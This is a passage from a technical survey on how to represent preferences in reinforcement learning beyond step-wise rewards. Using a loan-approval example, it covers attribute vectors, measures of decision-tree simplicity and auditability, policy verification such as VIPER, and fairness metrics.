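This equivalence assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. Suppose one lender tosses a coin for every applicant, while another tosses a coin for the first applicant and repeats that decision for everyone after. Both approve half of each group on average, so their occupancy measures are the same. But the second lender always treats consecutive applicants alike, while the first does so only half the time. So for policies with memory, a function of the trajectory can express some preferences that a function of the occupancy measure can't.

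### Scoring the mapping and the written policy

A function of the mapping can depend on what the policy would do in states it never reaches. It can therefore penalise the lender from the previous section, which has a discriminatory rule for returning applicants but never uses it because it denies every first-time applicant. However, changing a single decision could change the score by any amount, so testing a thousand policies need not help to predict the score of the next.

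Even this function can't depend on the size of a decision tree, because Subramani and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from states to action probabilities. The two-leaf and three-leaf loan trees are the same mapping, so none of their 17 formalisms can favour the shorter tree. This is true even of the most general formalism, which lets a person rank all policies in any order.

One could instead score a mapping by the size of the smallest tree that reproduces it. This would fairly measure how simple the decisions are, but an inspector has to read the tree that the lender actually uses. The smallest tree is also hard to find. *1-2-3-Go!* (2024), on policies for large families of environments, describes the usual way to turn a policy into a tree. If all states have the same action, the tree is a single leaf. Otherwise the procedure splits the states with a test and repeats this on each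 side until all the states in each leaf have the same action. The result reproduces the policy exactly, but finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical methods choose the tests by rules of thumb and may produce a larger tree than necessary.

A tree's size can also change without any visible change in behaviour. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) describes a controller that never reached three nodes of its tree in simulation runs covering 10,000 states, so the researchers could prune that part. Unlike removing the redundant income test from the loan tree, this pruning may change what the policy would do in states the runs did not cover.

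A score for the written policy can include everything in the earlier rows. But the search becomes larger, because each mapping has many written forms. Most of the usual training methods also no longer apply directly, because changes to the written form are discrete, such as adding a leaf to a decision tree.

### Rankings without a score

Every representation so far gives each policy a number, but some rankings can't be represented that way. Suppose the lender cares first about the approval rate in group B and uses the rate in group A only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next.

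Subramani and colleagues prove that no real-valued function represents such an ordering. For each approval rate in B, the function would have to assign a range of scores, because the rate in A can still vary. These ranges could not overlap, because any increase in B's rate outweighs any change in A's. Each range would contain a fraction, so every possible rate in B would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

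The lender can still state the rule for comparing two policies directly. It can also use a single number with little loss if it rounds both rates to the nearest 0.1 percentage point. The score 1,001 × (rate in B) + (rate in A) then gives the right order, because the smallest possible rise in B's rate adds 1.001 to the score, while A's rate can add at most 1.

Without a score to maximise, it is less obvious that a best policy exists. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies this problem using a model called a Direct Preference Process. The model consists of the possible observations and actions, a time limit, an environment and, instead of a reward function, a preference relation that compares probability distributions over trajectories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur,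 continuing with it is at least as good as continuing with any other policy.

A deterministic optimal policy exists if the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same option C, in the same proportions, leaves the mixture containing B at least as good. This is weaker than the independence axiom because mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie, though it may not reverse a preference or break a tie. The proof works backwards from the last decision, choosing a best action after each possible history, then a best action one step earlier given those later choices, and so on. Consistency ensures that improving one possible continuation never makes the whole plan worse.

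One of their examples is an unacceptable risk, which for the lender could be insolvency. The lender then ranks policies with no chance of insolvency by expected profit and places all others below them, ordered only by how likely insolvency is. These preferences are consistent, but they violate independence, since two policies with different profits tie once each is mixed with the same chance of insolvency. An optimal policy therefore exists, but no reward expresses the goal, even one that depends on the full history. The same is true of preferences with a tie-breaker, like the lexicographic ordering above.

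Complete and transitive preferences don't guarantee that there is a policy that is optimal at every point. In a counterexample from Colaço Carr and colleagues, the agent should take a certain action as rarely as possible when judged from the start, but as often as possible once one particular opening has occurred. A policy that is optimal from the start must avoid the action even after that opening, so no policy is optimal at both points.

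The theorem also doesn't cover a lender that wants the smallest gap in approval rates between groups A and B. "Approve A only" and "approve B only" tie, because both have a gap of 100 percentage points. Mixing each policy equally with "approve B only" breaks the tie, which consistency forbids. The first mixture approves each group half the time and has no gap, while the second still has a gap of 100 points. The theorem is therefore more useful for strict priorities and intolerable risks than for fairness between groups. An optimal policy may still exist for this lender, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

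### Judging a representation by more than what it can express

Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms are tractable to optimise in general. They don't test this, and they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to future work. The suspicion is reasonable, because an arbitrary function lacks the structure an algorithm needs to exploit.

The more practical formalisms don't form a neat scale. Subramani and colleagues find five that can each express an ordering the other four can't:

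- the average reward per step over an endless run
- temporal logic, which states conditions such as "always" or "eventually"
- reward machines
- step-wise rewards with an added term for how randomly the policy acts
- a function applied to the expected return of one step-wise reward.

For example, temporal logic can score a lender by the probability that it never leaks customer data. If every applicant brings the same nonzero chance of a leak, however small, a leak is certain over an endless run, so the lender scores 0. A lender that never leaks scores 1. A reward machine can't reproduce this jump, because with discounting a tiny chance of a leak changes the return only slightly. But temporal logic counts each run as either a success or a failure, so if nothing happens by chance, it can't rank three policies from best to worst, although a step-wise reward can.

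Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that every representation of preferences involves a tension between expressiveness, structure and tractability. A list of comparisons between entire histories of the universe could record almost any preference, but it would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. They think reward and utility functions are useful largely because they are compact, and that any replacement should be compact too.

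In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics. A goal's syntax is the form in which an agent represents it, and its semantics is the preference ordering that the form refers to. Two forms with the same meaning can differ in usefulness. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" are roughly the same goal, but the second is easier to start planning from. Similarly, an algorithm that learns the full distribution of returns but ranks policies by their average return expresses the same preferences as one that learns only the average, but the extra information can help it generalise.

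Abel and Ho propose judging goal languages by how well they support computation, composition, generalisation and efficient learning, as well as by what they can express. They list several languages, including constrained objectives, that express more than step-wise rewards and still allow dynamic programming, a standard method that solves a long problem one step at a time. They list the computational properties of satisficing, which means accepting anything good enough, as unknown. The lender that wants "at least an even chance" has a satisficing goal. The paper doesn't measure how the languages perform on the proposed criteria.

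Composition matters most when a person cares about several attributes. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a large cheese and a small blue one, or the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best routes for these two goals could send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals before planning gives a route that collects all three. Similarly, a lender should combine its goals of profit and fairness before looking for a policy, because averaging its most profitable policy with its fairest one may not give a good compromise.

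### Attribute vectors and preference weights

The attribute vector is a practical compromise. It gives up the ability to express arbitrary preferences in exchange for a short description that works for any policy. Milani and colleagues define it with a function φ, which takes a policy π and information E about the environment and returns d numbers. A person's utility is then a weighted sum of those numbers:

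f(π) = φ(π, E) = (f₁, f₂, …, f_d)

u(π) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d

Because φ can depend on the written policy, the attributes can come from any row of the earlier table, such as the average number of broken promises, the approval gap, the treatment of returning customers, or the number of leaves. This weighted sum can therefore express preferences that a weighted sum of step-wise rewards can't.

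The earlier loan example gave the approval rate a weight of 0.3 and fairness a weight of 0.8. If fairness is defined as 1 minus the approval gap, the lopsided policy scores 0.5 and the even policy scores 1. Both policies approve five in six applicants, weighted by occupancy. The lopsided policy therefore has a utility of 0.3 × 5/6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the even policy has 0.3 × 5/6 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.05. The even policy has the higher utility, although the two tied on expected return. Two weights are enough to rank every possible policy, so a person's comparisons of a few policies can reveal how they would judge others.

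The weights depend on the scales of the attributes. Suppose every policy has a fairness score between 0.95 and 1, while approval rates range from 0.2 to 0.9. Fairness can then change the utility by at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the approval rate by up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the approval rate would determine most comparisons despite its smaller weight. If fairness were measured in percentage points, the same preferences would give it a weight 100 times smaller.

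Milani and colleagues assume that the mapping from policies to attributes is "known and sufficient to describe preferences", but the mapping may be unknown, insufficient, or both.

The attributes are known only if someone can say how to calculate them. This is easy for the number of leaves but harder for many things that people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether an action is helpful requires estimating what the other person wants and whether the action contributed to it. They warn that treating such concepts as simple features loses much of their meaning. This objection isn't decisive, because φ may be any well-defined computation, including an elaborate one, but someone still has to write that computation.

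The attributes are sufficient only if two policies with the same vector are equally good. Suppose the vector contains profit, the approval gap and the number of leaves, and two trees have identical vectors, but one tests income and the other tests the applicant's postcode. A regulator may strongly prefer the tree that tests income, but the model assigns them equal value. Omitting the choice of test from the vector can also distort the weights on the other attributes. If the trees that use postcodes happen to be shorter, the regulator's choices against them will look like a dislike of short trees.

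A weighted sum also needs an exact exchange rate between attributes, which a regulator may not have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations such as interval-valued utilities for such cases. The regulator might say only that an extra leaf lowers utility by between 0.01 and 0.03. If the extra leaf also brings a fairness gain worth 0.02, the two policies are left unranked. If the gain is worth 0.05, the larger tree is better for every value in that range.

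### Compromises that linear weights miss

Suppose a lender scores policies on profit and simplicity, each from 0 to 1, and has three candidates. A huge decision tree scores (1, 0), a single rule that denies everyone scores (0, 1), and a medium-sized tree scores (0.45, 0.45). Many people would choose the medium-sized tree, which is on the Pareto frontier because no other candidate is at least as good on both attributes.

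The compromise policy is never optimal under non-negative weights, unless both weights are zero and all three policies tie. With weights w₁ and w₂, the two extreme policies have utilities w₁ and w₂, and the compromise has utility 0.45(w₁ + w₂). The better extreme has a utility of at least the average of the two, 0.5(w₁ + w₂), which is higher than the compromise's utility whenever either weight is positive.

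How much this matters depends on the attributes. If both were expected returns, the lender could toss a coin at the start to choose between the two extreme policies and score (0.5, 0.5) on average. The compromise at (0.45, 0.45) would then be worse on both attributes, so it should be rejected, as it is under linear weights. But simplicity doesn't average like this, because an inspector would have to read both policies. Linear weights are therefore more likely to rule out a good compromise when some attributes are structural. Even with expected returns, they can't make (0.5, 0.5) the only best choice, since equal weights give it the same utility as both extremes.

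Several non-linear rules choose the medium-sized tree:

| Rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 0.5, higher is better | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Lowest attribute, higher is better | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Number of attributes that reach 0.4, higher is better | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest shortfall from the ideal (1, 1), lower is better | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The Tchebycheff rule scores a policy by its largest shortfall. It usually multiplies each shortfall by a weight, so a person can still say which attribute matters more, and with suitable weights it can reach any point on the Pareto frontier. Its drawback is that the slope of the score changes abruptly when a different attribute becomes the worst. Smooth versions replace the maximum with a similar function that has no sharp corners, which suits algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff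 Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this approach to training policies, with priorities such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three objectives.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention constraints and lexicographic orderings as ways to combine values. A lender that requires a simplicity of at least 0.4 and then maximises profit would choose the medium-sized tree. A lender that uses a lexicographic ordering would not choose that tree, because it would pick the policy that scores 1 on whichever attribute it ranks first.

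Another option is to keep the weighted sum and change the attributes. Milani and colleagues note that a suitable choice of φ can capture non-linear preferences. If the lender adds the lower of the two scores as an extra attribute, the candidates become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.45). With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, their utilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.54, so the compromise wins. The utility is still linear in the weights, so the weights remain easy to estimate. But each added attribute means another weight to learn, and someone has to suspect that people want a balance before adding an attribute for it.

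## Measuring simplicity and auditability

Researchers usually include simplicity in an attribute vector by counting the parts of the written policy. Auditability needs several measures because it depends on what an inspector wants to establish.

### Counting the parts of a policy

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score above 700. It also approves applicants with a score above 600 if they earn over 40,000 and have no unpaid debt. It denies everyone else. One way to write this policy is a tree that tests the score first:

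1. If the score is above 700, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the score is 600 or below, deny.
3. Otherwise, if income is 40,000 or less, deny.
4. Otherwise, deny if there is unpaid debt and approve if there is none.

Another tree tests income first, then debt if income is high, and the score last:

- Income of 40,000 or less: approve if the score is above 700.
- Income over 40,000 and unpaid debt: approve if the score is above 700.
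- Income over 40,000 and no unpaid debt: approve if the score is above 600.

| Measure | Score-first tree | Income-first tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 5 | 6 |
| Nodes (tests plus leaves) | 9 | 11 |
| Depth (most tests for any applicant) | 4 | 3 |
| Inputs used | 3 | 3 |
| Average tests per applicant | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The averages assume that 60% of applicants score above 700, 20% score between 600 and 700, and half of each band earns over 40,000.

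The two trees make the same decision about every applicant, so no step-wise reward can separate them. One has fewer leaves and nodes, but the other is shallower, so which is simpler depends on the measure. Leaf and node counts measure how much there is to read, and depth measures the longest single decision. An attribute vector shouldn't include both leaf and node counts. A binary tree with n leaves always has 2n − 1 nodes, so the division of weight between the two counts can't be inferred from a person's choices.

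Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use the number of leaves as their measure and describe it as invariant to syntactic variations. The lender's trees are a counterexample, since they compute the same function but one has five leaves and the other has six. Ringer and Tokic also merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which would remove the redundant income test from the three-leaf tree in earlier sections but wouldn't turn the income-first tree into the score-first one.

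A policy can also be a program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wrote policies in a purpose-built language so that people could read them and symbolic tools could check them. The lender's policy fits on one line: approve if score > 700 or (score > 600 and income > 40,000 and no debt). But program length depends on the language, and a short call to a library function may hide thousands of operations. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, dealt with this by "unfolding" every policy into plain Python with no hidden operations, then measuring each program's size in bytes and the time it took to choose an action.

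A neural network has no leaves, so researchers count its weights or use measures such as size and running time. These proxies have several weaknesses:

- A network uses all its weights for each decision, while a tree uses only one path, so counts of weights and nodes aren't comparable.
- Before unfolding, Kohler and colleagues found that policies of the same kind ran at almost the same speed despite very different numbers of parameters.
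- Verification times for trees and networks come from different software, so they partly measure the software.

Counts also don't reflect what each part contains. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reduced a bridge-maintenance policy to a decision tree with one test and two leaves, with performance comparable to a neural network's. But the test is oblique, meaning it compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. An inspector may find this test harder to check than several tests that each use one input.

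### Simplicity as information cost

Another approach ignores how the policy is written and measures how far its choices depart from a default policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the policy approves an applicant with probability p and the default does so with probability q, the cost in bits is:

cost = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the default is a coin toss. Always approving then differs from the default by 1 bit per decision, approving five in six differs by 0.35 bits, and tossing a coin differs by 0 bits. In the earlier example with alternating groups and γ = 0.5, the total difference is 4/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1.33 bits for the lopsided policy and 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 bits for the even policy. With this default, the difference for each decision equals 1 bit minus the decision's entropy, a standard measure of randomness, so penalising the difference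 is the same as rewarding randomness.

Unlike the number of leaves, information cost adds up over steps. Subramani and colleagues include it in a formalism called regularised reinforcement learning:

J(π) = average over runs of Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − α F(π(sₜ))]

Here F is a function of the action probabilities in the current state, and α sets the size of the penalty. The penalty resembles a step-wise reward, but its value for the same transition depends on the policy. An approval contributes log₂(p/q) to the divergence, which is 1 bit if the policy always approves and 0.74 bits if it approves five times in six. A step-wise reward must give the same number in both cases.

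The difference affects which policy is best. Suppose an approval earns 0.3 on average, α is 0.2 per bit, and decisions don't affect later applicants. The only optimal policy then approves about 74% of applicants at random. No step-wise reward can make a random policy the only optimal one.

Information cost is a poor measure of how easy a policy is to read. The score-first and income-first trees have the same cost under any default. The one-leaf tree "approve everyone" has the highest possible cost when the default is a coin toss, even though no tree is smaller.

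### What an audit costs

Auditability is how easily an outsider can establish what a policy will do. It might be measured by an inspector's time, computing time, or the number of cases to check, and the result depends on what the outsider wants to know about the policy.

The simplest question about a policy is what it will do in a particular case. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trace such decisions by hand in *ReShap*. In a simulated moon landing, their decision tree checks the lander's vertical speed, then its rotation, then its vertical speed again, and fires the main engine. A linear formula for the same task requires adding eight weighted inputs and a constant, then rounding the total to the number of an action.

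Tracing a decision doesn't always explain it. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. The trace is still short, but it only shows conditions such as "feature 13" being above 0.81. Qian and colleagues also cut the trees they print to three levels but report the performance of the full trees, so a reader who traces a printed tree isn't checking the policy whose performance was reported.

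A regulator might instead ask whether a policy uses a particular input, such as the applicant's group. A tree that never tests the group can't use it directly, although another input may serve as a proxy for it. If the tree does test the group, that test may not affect any decision. An inspector can check by looking for two possible applicants who differ only in group and receive different decisions, which involves comparing each approving leaf with each denying leaf.

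For neural networks, researchers often use Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected decision when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs. Qian and colleagues use a version that estimates the missing inputs from the known ones, which can give credit to an input that the policy ignores. Suppose two groups of applicants, A and B, are equally large, and a lender approves exactly the applicants with high incomes, who make up 80% of A and 40% of B. Learning that an applicant is from B lowers the expected approval rate from 60% to 40%. For a high-income applicant from B, group therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.1 and income gets 0.5.

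Formal verification proves that a property holds for every case in a given set. Suppose a regulator forbids loans to anyone who has unpaid debt and a score of 700 or below. The score-first tree has two leaves that approve loans. One requires a score above 700 and the other requires no unpaid debt, so the tree complies with the rule for every possible applicant. For larger trees, a program called a solver does this check.

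Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish checks on single decisions from checks on whole runs, such as checking whether a lender ever becomes insolvent. Checks on whole runs also require a model of how the environment responds. Even checks on single decisions are NP-hard for neural networks, and the time they take can grow exponentially with the network's size.

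### Extracting a tree with VIPER

One response to this difficulty is to replace the network with a tree. Training trees directly had worked badly. An earlier method scored only 104.3 out of 200 at balancing a pole on a cart after 200,000 practice runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a neural policy first and then fits a tree to its decisions:

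1. Train the neural policy, and estimate the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s and following the neural policy afterwards.
2. Run the neural policy, and record the states it visits and the action it takes in each.
3. Weight each state by the neural policy's expected return there minus the return from the worst action.
4. Sample states according to these weights, and fit a tree to them with a standard algorithm.
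5. Run the new tree, label each state it visits with the neural policy's action, and add these examples to the data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and keep the tree that performs best in tests.

The weights make the tree more accurate where mistakes do the most harm. A lender loses little by misjudging a borderline applicant for a small loan, but one very large bad loan could ruin it. Step 5 is necessary because the tree's mistakes can lead to states that the neural policy never visited.

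VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that played the video game Pong perfectly, using positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels. DAGGER, an older method without the weights, needed 7,967 nodes.

Bastani and colleagues then verified several properties of their trees. One was robustness, meaning how far the inputs can change before the action does. Checking robustness took under three seconds per state for the Pong tree. For a neural network, an existing tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

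In a simplified version of Pong, the solver found a starting position from which a 31-node tree could lose. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the problem, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original neural network didn't have this flaw, so extracting a tree can introduce new errors. A proof about the tree also doesn't apply to the network.

On the pole-balancing task, a decision tree with one test and two leaves achieved a perfect score. Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole stays up, but only for ten steps and with simplified physics.

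### Verification after VIPER

Later researchers improved on VIPER's trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* shows that these trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extracts tree programs that people can edit. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies whether proofs about trees also hold for the original networks. In simulations, the networks' results differed from the verified ones by less than 0.6 percentage points, which is encouraging evidence about the networks but not a proof.

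*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verified much longer runs. It starts with a box containing every possible starting state, splits the box along the tree's tests so that one action applies throughout each piece, and calculates where each piece can go next. It repeats this until a piece leaves the safe region or the time limit is reached. The boxes are slightly too large, so the method can raise false alarms, but a verdict of "safe" is a proof.

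König and colleagues tested six pole-balancing trees with almost perfect average scores, three of them from VIPER. All six passed a ten-step safety check, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps, and two of the VIPER trees did fail. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, which ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. The reward in this task covers the safety rule completely, so the scores were high because averaging hides rare failures, not because the reward was badly chosen.

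To improve the tree, VESPA also starts some of its further training from states that led to possible failures. In a task where a car must escape from a valley, this produced a provably safe tree in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 when all further training used ordinary starting states. In pole balancing, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

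These tasks have at most four inputs and exact equations of motion. No lender has exact equations for how applicants respond to its decisions, so a proof about the long-term effects of a loan policy would be only as reliable as the model of those responses. Proofs about single decisions don't need such a model.

### How much performance trees lose

Kohler and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, on about 40,000 policies. They trained decision trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and small neural networks to imitate existing neural policies on classic control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. They then unfolded the best policies and ran each for 100 new episodes on the same processor. They used size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading a whole policy, and time per action as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision.

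The simpler policies almost always matched the originals on classic control problems, but on average they did worse on robot tasks and Atari games. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The best kind of policy varied by task, with a tree giving the best trade-off in Pong and a small neural network in the moon-landing task. The simplicity ranking also depended on the measure, since trees took less time per action than networks, but a network could be smaller.

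Ringer and Tokic compared neural policies with trees of up to 1,024 leaves:

| Task | Neural policy's reward | Tree's reward | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |
| Moon landing | 149 | 233 | 156% |

They suggest that the limit on leaves probably explains the large losses. The VIPER experiments fit this explanation, because a much larger tree, with 9,757 nodes, kept 96% of the reward on the running robot. But that tree imitated a weaker neural policy, which may have been easier to copy. In the moon-landing task, the tree did better than its teacher, perhaps because the simpler policy generalised better.

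Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their best method removes the parts the policy uses least, reruns the pruned tree, and keeps the change if the reward doesn't fall too much. The results were uneven. In a version of the moon-landing task with continuous controls, a tree kept 90% of the neural policy's reward with 1,024 leaves, 62% with 126 and 78% with 32. Rewards varied widely between episodes, so small differences mean little.

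Pruning of this kind could also remove a rule that matters only in rare cases, such as the 12 failures in 100 million that König and colleagues found. Losing such a rule would barely change the average reward, so anyone who needs a safety guarantee should verify the tree after pruning it.

A tree's rate of agreement with the original policy is also a poor guide to its performance. In one of Qian and colleagues' moon-landing comparisons, a tree matched the neural policy's action in 78% of states and a logistic regression matched it in 73%. Yet the tree earned only 46% of the neural policy's return, while the logistic regression earned 198%. In two Atari games, their trees kept almost all of the return, excluding cases where the neural policy was trivial to copy because it always took the same action.

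### Whether small policies are easier to understand

Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that the measures agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations and gave different ratings to models of different sizes. But they didn't test their own policies on people. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one, and call for user studies.

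The few studies of people tracing reinforcement learning policies don't settle how a policy's size affects the task. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) timed 15 people as they worked out the actions of a tree, a list of rules and a small neural network, so it compared forms more than sizes. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to trace decisions in four states, but everyone used the same tree.

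Better evidence comes from a different kind of algorithm, one that ranks social media posts. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people posts ranked by one of 25 such algorithms. Without seeing the algorithm, participants predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm used a single familiar concept in the way a person would, and 54% of the time otherwise, compared with 50% for guessing.

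Simple computation didn't guarantee that people could predict a ranking. Counting commas or first-person pronouns takes very little code, but people predicted the resulting rankings little better than chance. They did far better when a large language model ranked posts by writing quality, even though the model is much more complex. A small decision tree for loans could likewise be hard to predict if it used an unfamiliar input.

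A readable policy can still be useful. Participants who described the algorithm's rule exactly were right 97.5% of the time, so the main difficulty was discovering the rule, not applying it. An inspector who has the tree doesn't need to discover the rule. The number of leaves is therefore a reasonable measure of how much an inspector must read, but a weak measure of how well an applicant who sees only decisions will understand the policy.

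### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is one reason to measure these properties, and Milani and colleagues name it as a source of attributes. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with some exceptions, and sets three relevant duties for such systems:

- Logging (Article 12): the system must be able to record events automatically.
- Transparency (Article 13): the organisations that use the system must be able to interpret its output, and must receive instructions for using it.
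- Human oversight (Article 14): people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, and override or stop it.

The Act doesn't require a decision tree or set a maximum size for a policy. Logs help an inspector reconstruct past decisions, but they don't make a policy auditable in the sense used here, because a lender could keep perfect logs of a neural network whose future decisions are very hard to predict.

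These three duties don't yet apply to lenders. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), an amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring and similar uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the oversight requirements. A separate duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI took effect on 2 August 2026.

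## Measuring fairness

An inspector can count the leaves of a loan decision tree by reading it, but to measure fairness between groups, the inspector has to compare what happens to many applicants over a long period.

### Why one decision is not enough

Like the short clips in the earlier example, a single decision can't show whether a lender favours A, and even a handful of decisions shows little. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of an employer that has seen three candidates from each group and hired one from A and two from B. The hiring rates differ by 1/3, but tossing a fair coin for each candidate would produce a difference at least this large 69% of the time. Measuring fairness over a period fixed in advance creates another problem, because a policy can treat the groups equally until the period ends and then favour one of them.

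Loan decisions also affect later applications. In a simulation in *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019), a denial can reduce an applicant's ability to repay future loans, for example because they turn to more expensive credit. The paper cites earlier findings that a fairness rule can harm the minority group if it ignores this feedback.

### Three measures for a lender

The simplest measure compares approval rates. Researchers call equal rates demographic parity:

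P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

One can calculate the gap between the two rates from the occupancy measure m:

gap(π) = | m(A, approve)/m(A) − m(B, approve)/m(B) |

Here m(A) is the occupancy of all decisions about A. For the lopsided policy, this gives |(4/3)/(4/3) − (1/3)/(2/3)| = 0.5, the same 50-point gap as before. Discounting makes early decisions affect this gap more than later ones.

The approval rate doesn't show how much a loan helps the person who gets it. A broader approach gives each group its own expected return, J_A or J_B, which adds up the benefits to that group's members instead of the lender's profit. One can then judge a policy by the worst-off group:

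worst(π) = min(J_A(π), J_B(π))

A generalised Gini welfare function also counts the better-off group, but gives it less weight. It sorts the returns from lowest, J₍₁₎, to highest, J₍₂₎, and adds them up with decreasing weights:

Gini(π) = w₁J₍₁₎ + w₂J₍₂₎, where w₁ > w₂ > 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 1

With more groups there are more terms. Equal weights would give the plain average, and as w₁ approaches 1 the score approaches the worst-off group's return. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopts this function because it has three properties:

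- Efficiency: the score rises if one group gains and no group loses.
- Impartiality: swapping the two groups' returns doesn't change the score.
- Equity: moving some return from the better-off group to the worse-off one raises the score, provided the amount is smaller than the difference between them.

For two groups, the formula equals the average return minus (w₁ − w₂)/2 times the difference between their returns. A lender whose attribute vector contains the average and the difference can therefore express Gini welfare with ordinary preference weights.

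### When the measures disagree

Suppose the lender has three policies to choose from and each group's return is ten times its approval rate, so approving 40% of a group gives that group a return of 4.

| Policy | Approval gap | Worst-off return | Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Gini, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 40% of A and 40% of B | 0 points | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Approve 70% of A and 50% of B | 20 points | 5 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
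| Approve 100% of A and 45% of B | 55 points | 4.5 | 6.15 | 5.05 |

The approval gap is smallest under the first policy, although both groups get more loans under either alternative. A lender that denied everyone would also have a gap of zero. The worst-off measure is highest under the second policy, but it doesn't count how much A would gain from the third. Gini welfare is highest under the third policy with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and under the second with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

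Equal approval rates can also leave a group worse off when loans can harm borrowers. Suppose a repaid loan benefits the borrower by 1 and a default harms them by 2, and that 90% of borrowers in group A repay but only 60% in group B. If the lender approves everyone, the average benefit is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in A and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 in B, so group B would be better off with no loans.

Some measures take repayment into account. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the applicants who would repay, and equalised odds also requires equal rates among those who wouldn't. Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, and the lender can tell exactly who they are. Approving only those applicants satisfies both conditions, but the groups' overall approval rates differ by 30 percentage points.

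The choice between linear weights and the other measures matters most when a policy can balance the groups' returns. Suppose policy X gives groups A and B returns of 10 and 2, policy Y gives them 2 and 10, and an even mixture of the two gives 6 and 6. In the table, a and b are fixed weights on the returns of A and B.

| Policy | Return to A | Return to B | Worst-off return | Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Linear weights |
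|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 10a + 2b |
| Y | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 2a + 10b |
| Even mixture | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6a + 6b |

The worst-off measure and Gini welfare both rank the mixture first. Linear weights can't, as in the earlier choice between profit and simplicity, because the mixture's score, 6a + 6b, is the average of the scores for X and Y. Gini welfare avoids this because it gives the larger weight to whichever group is worse off, which is B under X and A under Y. A step-wise reward has the same limitation as linear weights, by the theorem of Skalse and Abate.

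### Fair on average or fair in every run

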